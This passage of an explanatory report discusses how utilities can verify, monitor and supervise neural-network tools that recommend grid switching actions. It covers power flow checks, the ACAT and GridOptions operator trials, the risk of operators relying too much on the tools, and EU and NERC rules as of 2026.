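Tests can't cover every operating condition, so the utility also needs to check each recommendation before anyone uses it. Software applies the proposed switching to a copy of the latest state estimate and runs a power flow calculation. It then repeats the contingency analysis, because a layout that is safe now may become unsafe when something fails. On a grid with 186 lines, this takes 187 calculations, one for the intact grid and one for each line outage.

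Suppose the model recommends splitting a substation in two. With the split, line A would carry 1,090 megawatts after the loss of line B, instead of 1,200. But the check shows that, after the split, losing a third line would push the flow on a fourth to 640 megawatts, 40 above its emergency limit. The software rejects the recommendation before the operator sees it.

This works because checking a remedy takes far less computation than finding one. With 500 possible switching actions, checking all 124,750 pairs would take more than 23 million power flow calculations, while checking ten recommended pairs takes 1,870. The neural network can be hard to interpret and often wrong, as long as the ten pairs usually include a good one.

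No similar check exists for a demand forecast. If a model predicts at noon that the city will use 3,100 megawatts at seven o'clock, no calculation can show in advance whether it is right. Disagreement from a second model is a useful warning, but the two may also share an error, as ERCOT's models did during Winter Storm Elliott. Operators therefore have to rely on the model's record and on reserves.

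The check's errors also have to be independent of the network's. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is harmful and the check misses one in 50 of those. If the misses are independent, one recommendation in 5,000 is harmful and gets through. But suppose one in 1,000 is harmful because the control room's data has the wrong status for a line. The power flow check uses the same data, so it will miss all of these, and about 1.2 recommendations in 1,000 will be harmful and get through. Correcting the data would then improve safety more than improving the network.

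Hard limits are fixed rules that apply whatever the model recommends, such as never splitting the grid into separate parts. Operators' experience is a good source of these limits. Researchers, including staff from the grid companies Elia and TenneT, showed operators possible grid layouts, asked whether they would use them, and turned their reasons for refusing into constraints (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, 2026).

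The software also needs something safe to do after it rejects an action. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a check that blocked any action predicted to load a line above 98 percent of its limit and did nothing instead. Each run on a 14-substation grid included a forced line outage and lasted up to 200 steps:

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
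| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned agent alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned agent with check | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level agent with check | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The check tripled the first agent's survival time, but power lines still went well over their limits, probably because doing nothing doesn't help a grid that is already overloaded. On a larger grid, every version lasted the full 200 steps, even without a check. The paper is weak evidence because it is an unfinished draft with a note where the charts should be, and it describes the larger grid as having 118 buses but only 59 lines, too few to connect them.

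Krame Kadurha and colleagues provide better evidence. An existing optimisation program running alone completed only 70 of the 764 weeks, fewer than doing nothing. Their controller, which simulated the program's suggestions and actions from other sources before using any, completed 706. Without the program, it completed 631. The program's suggestions were therefore valuable only when checked. The controller also looked for a longer-lasting action if an overload persisted and its chosen action failed within 40 simulated minutes. Without this check, it completed 688 weeks instead of 706.

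A remedy that operators already know is usually a better fallback than doing nothing, and a slower conventional optimiser may be even better. The utility has to test the fallback too, including what happens if the power flow calculation fails to converge.

### Watching for decline

A network that passes every test can still get worse as the grid changes. One warning sign is that the power flow check starts rejecting more of its recommendations. If the check rejected 4 in 100 during shadow mode and rejects 12 of the next 100, an increase that large would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times, assuming the cases are independent. But the power flow check only catches harmful recommendations. Engineers can also compare a sample of the network's advice with the best remedy found by a slow, thorough search, to see whether the advice has become safe but mediocre.

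Each retrained version needs its own test, on enough cases to rule out luck. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller deliberately kept some lines out of service, and it was set to switch to a different set of lines if that set did significantly better in ten training scenarios. In the first comparison, the alternative set led by 16.5 points, so the controller adopted it, but the score on the 208 validation weeks rose by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. When the controller repeated the comparison in the final phase, the same set was 4.2 points behind.

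### ACAT and its one participant

Testing a tool that advises operators also means testing how people use it. Researchers at PNNL, the US national laboratory, ran an early test of this kind with ACAT, a prototype that uses a neural network to recommend ways of making a grid safe against a possible outage. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) reports the trial, which had one participant. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes him as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems and experience of real-time control room operation.

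He spent three part-days in a replica control room, the first of which included training. He then dealt with seven scenarios on a simulated 118-bus grid, each with and without ACAT but never twice on the same day. The table gives his times in minutes, using his first attempt without ACAT:

| Problem | Difficulty | Without ACAT | With ACAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High voltage in the north | Easy | 9.9 | 0 (solved from memory) |
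| High voltage in the west | Easy | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| Overloads after losing a large line | Easy | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| Overload after losing a transformer | Medium | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Risk of voltage collapse | Medium | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| Voltage collapse across the west | Medium | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Possible blackout | Hard | 9.3 | 12.4 |

He was slower with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. Familiarity also affected the times. When he repeated three of the scenarios without ACAT, he needed only about three minutes for each.

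He said that interpreting ACAT's advice took longer than solving the problem himself. ACAT identified places by bus number, while operators know them by name. It too often recommended cutting off customers, which he never needed to do. His average trust in ACAT in five of the scenarios ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures.

The results didn't always justify his distrust. In the transformer scenario, he took almost twice as long with ACAT but solved the problem with about half as much intervention, measured by a score that counts switching and changes in generation. He had already seen the scenario once, which may have helped. In the hardest scenario, the conventional contingency analysis found no solution, but he removed every violation with ACAT.

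Human review can fail even after a plan passes a check, because the operator may not carry out the whole plan. In the voltage collapse scenario, an operator with ACAT available found a plan that removed every violation in the study software. He then left out one of its steps on the main console because he was confident that he didn't need it, and violations remained.

A trial with one person can't show how operators in general would respond. ACAT was also at an early stage, and its network was trained for a single fixed layout. But the trial revealed two faults that an accuracy score would probably have missed: the bus numbers and the excessive load shedding.

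### GridOptions at TenneT

GridOptions has gone further, into the control room of TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator. It suggests ways of rearranging substations to relieve congestion the next day. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe a first version that covered nine substations in one part of the 110-kilovolt grid. It worked as follows:

1. It used the DC approximation to calculate flows for every permitted layout and every period of the next day, with and without outages.
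2. It discarded layouts that would overload lines and favoured those that would stay safe for many hours.
3. It combined the rest into plans for the whole day, trading off line loading against the amount of switching.
4. It picked 20 to 30 good plans that differed from one another, and TenneT's usual software checked them with the full power flow equations.

This version of GridOptions contained no trained model, although many people describe it as AI. It therefore provides good evidence about how operators use recommendations, but little about whether they can rely on a neural network. The developers list adding a learned model as a possible improvement, which could speed up the search without changing how the final check works.

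The developers report that fairly simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. They don't say how often the tool failed to help. They also suggest retesting the plans with real-time data, because day-ahead data usually contains errors.

In its first deployment, the tool chose from a fixed shortlist of plans, because offering new ones every day would have taken too much computing time and given operators too many unfamiliar layouts to study. The developers expected to update the shortlist about once a month, after reviewing new plans with operators. This lets people do much of the review without time pressure.

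*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of all eight of the tool's users, all senior operators. Each worked through 11 small tasks. All of them finished, four without any help, and their average score was 90 out of 100. Their trust in AI tools averaged 69. Only three operators rated usability and workload, and the researchers picked two of them because they had done so well on the tasks. The three gave the tool 92 for usability and zero for workload, which suggests that the tasks were much easier than a difficult evening in the control room.

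The researchers acknowledge that GridOptions never gave poor advice during the study. The results show that operators can use the tool, but not that they would notice a bad plan.

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, observed operators and found that their decisions depended heavily on the time available and the quality of the forecast. A day ahead, operators have time to question a plan but can't be sure what the grid will look like, whereas close to real time they know the problem but have little time to think. Experience with a day-ahead tool therefore doesn't show how operators would use the same advice during an emergency.

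### AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET, a European research project, is developing AI assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025, says the project had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, but gives no results from trials with operators. The project's 2026 competition, which Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered, has produced results, but no operators took part in the simulations.

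*AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) presents the project's software, which includes a module to predict when an agent is about to fail. If the module works, operators could take over before the failure. The project planned to bring the components together at RTE in April 2026 and runs until March 2027. LF Energy's *AINETUS* lists the open-source version as a "sandbox" project, so it is still at an early stage.

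### Can people catch the mistakes?

A utility that asks operators to approve every action needs evidence that they will reject the bad ones. Neither the ACAT trial nor the GridOptions study provides it. Of their nine participants, one mostly ignored the advice and the other eight never saw any that was deliberately poor. The best evidence on overreliance still comes from medicine. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased predictions made clinicians much less accurate.

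A better model may make mistakes harder to catch. If one recommendation in 100 is harmful and the model makes four a week, operators will see a harmful one about every 25 weeks. After months of good advice, they may approve the next recommendation without much thought. In the medical experiment, half of the predictions each clinician saw came from a biased model, so it can't show how people respond when errors are rare.

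Operators who review a model's recommendations can also reject good ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations are harmful, and operators catch 60 percent of these but also reject 5 percent of the good ones. They prevent six harmful actions and lose about 50 useful ones. The review is worthwhile if a harmful action does more than about eight times as much damage as missing a useful one. That is likely if the harmful action would cause a blackout, but much less likely if it would only cause some unnecessary switching.

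Utilities can measure these rates by planting bad recommendations in simulator training. If operators accept most of them, the utility should stop treating operator approval as a safeguard. Utilities can also check whether staff still understand the grid without the tool. PNNL's *Human Factors Research* describes training in which an instructor asked operators what had changed, what state the grid was in and what they expected next. Operators who do well in training may still do worse in a real emergency, when they are tired or have several problems at once.

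Too many warnings cause the opposite failure, alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding. In the Michigan sepsis study, only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis, because about 7 percent of hospital stays involved sepsis and the program missed most of those cases. Clinicians who find that most alerts are false may be slower to respond to the next one.

Grid operators have an advantage here because software can check many of the alarms. Suppose a screening model examines 1,000 outages every five minutes and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of them, or 60 an hour. That is far too many for a person to check. If the software runs the full power flow calculation on every flagged outage, the operator sees only the ones the calculation confirms.

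### Limited authority

The last stage lets the network act without approval, within narrow limits. The utility might allow it to use only switching plans that engineers have already approved, in one part of the grid, and only while every line is below 90 percent of its limit. The operator might have two minutes to cancel each action. Guarantees matter most at this stage. Formal verification could help show that the software stays within its limits, and the utility should withdraw the network's authority if it exceeds them or fails to hand back control.

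A good record at this stage wouldn't justify using the network in emergencies, because the limits would have prevented its use in them. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* cites research showing that automation errors have the most severe consequences when the level of automation is highest. Neither ACAT nor GridOptions can operate breakers, so their trials provide no evidence about this stage.

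### What the rules require in December 2026

Most of these checks are good engineering practice rather than legal requirements. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring them. It treats AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk, and their suppliers were due to meet strict requirements from 2 August 2026. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the EU published an amending law on 24 July 2026. The law postponed the deadline to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

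Not every AI system in an electricity company is high-risk. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. A demand forecast used to buy power probably doesn't fit this description. A neural network that relieves overloads may well fit, though its supplier could argue that the operator and the power flow check provide the protection.

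Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to test them against measures and thresholds set in advance, document their data, state their accuracy in the instructions and build in automatic record-keeping. People must be able to override the system, and suppliers must help them stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much. The Act sets no minimum accuracy. For electricity, suppliers can generally assess their own compliance without an outside body.

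The delay leaves some transparency duties in place, including those for AI systems that interact directly with people, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. These duties could apply to a language model assistant in a utility's planning department.

In North America, NERC's mandatory standards apply to grid operators' work regardless of what software they use. One of them, TOP-010, requires transmission operators to have a procedure for evaluating the quality of the analysis behind their real-time assessments and showing the result to the staff on shift. It also requires a monitor that alerts them when the alarm software fails, as it did unnoticed at FirstEnergy in 2003. The cybersecurity standards require security tests before certain software changes, but they don't require tests of accuracy. None of these standards sets a maximum error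 rate for a model, and NERC's 2024 white paper on AI is voluntary guidance.

New York's regulators are auditing how utilities use AI because they see a risk in growing dependency on it (Walton, 2026). A utility would struggle to answer an audit without a list of its models, a record of what each is allowed to do and the results of its tests, although an audit doesn't by itself set a standard of accuracy.

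Medical regulators have dealt more directly with models that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration allows a medical device manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the data and tests it will use for each, the results a new version must achieve, and the risks. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other significant changes still need one.

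A similar plan would suit the congestion network. It could allow monthly retraining on new layouts if each version passes a fixed set of power flow cases and a period in shadow mode. Adding a new kind of action would require a full review. Under a similar rule in the AI Act, systems that keep learning don't need a new assessment for changes that the supplier planned and documented at the first one.

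US law also exempts some clinical advice software from medical device regulation. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that such a review protects patients, since explanations did little to help clinicians notice a biased model.
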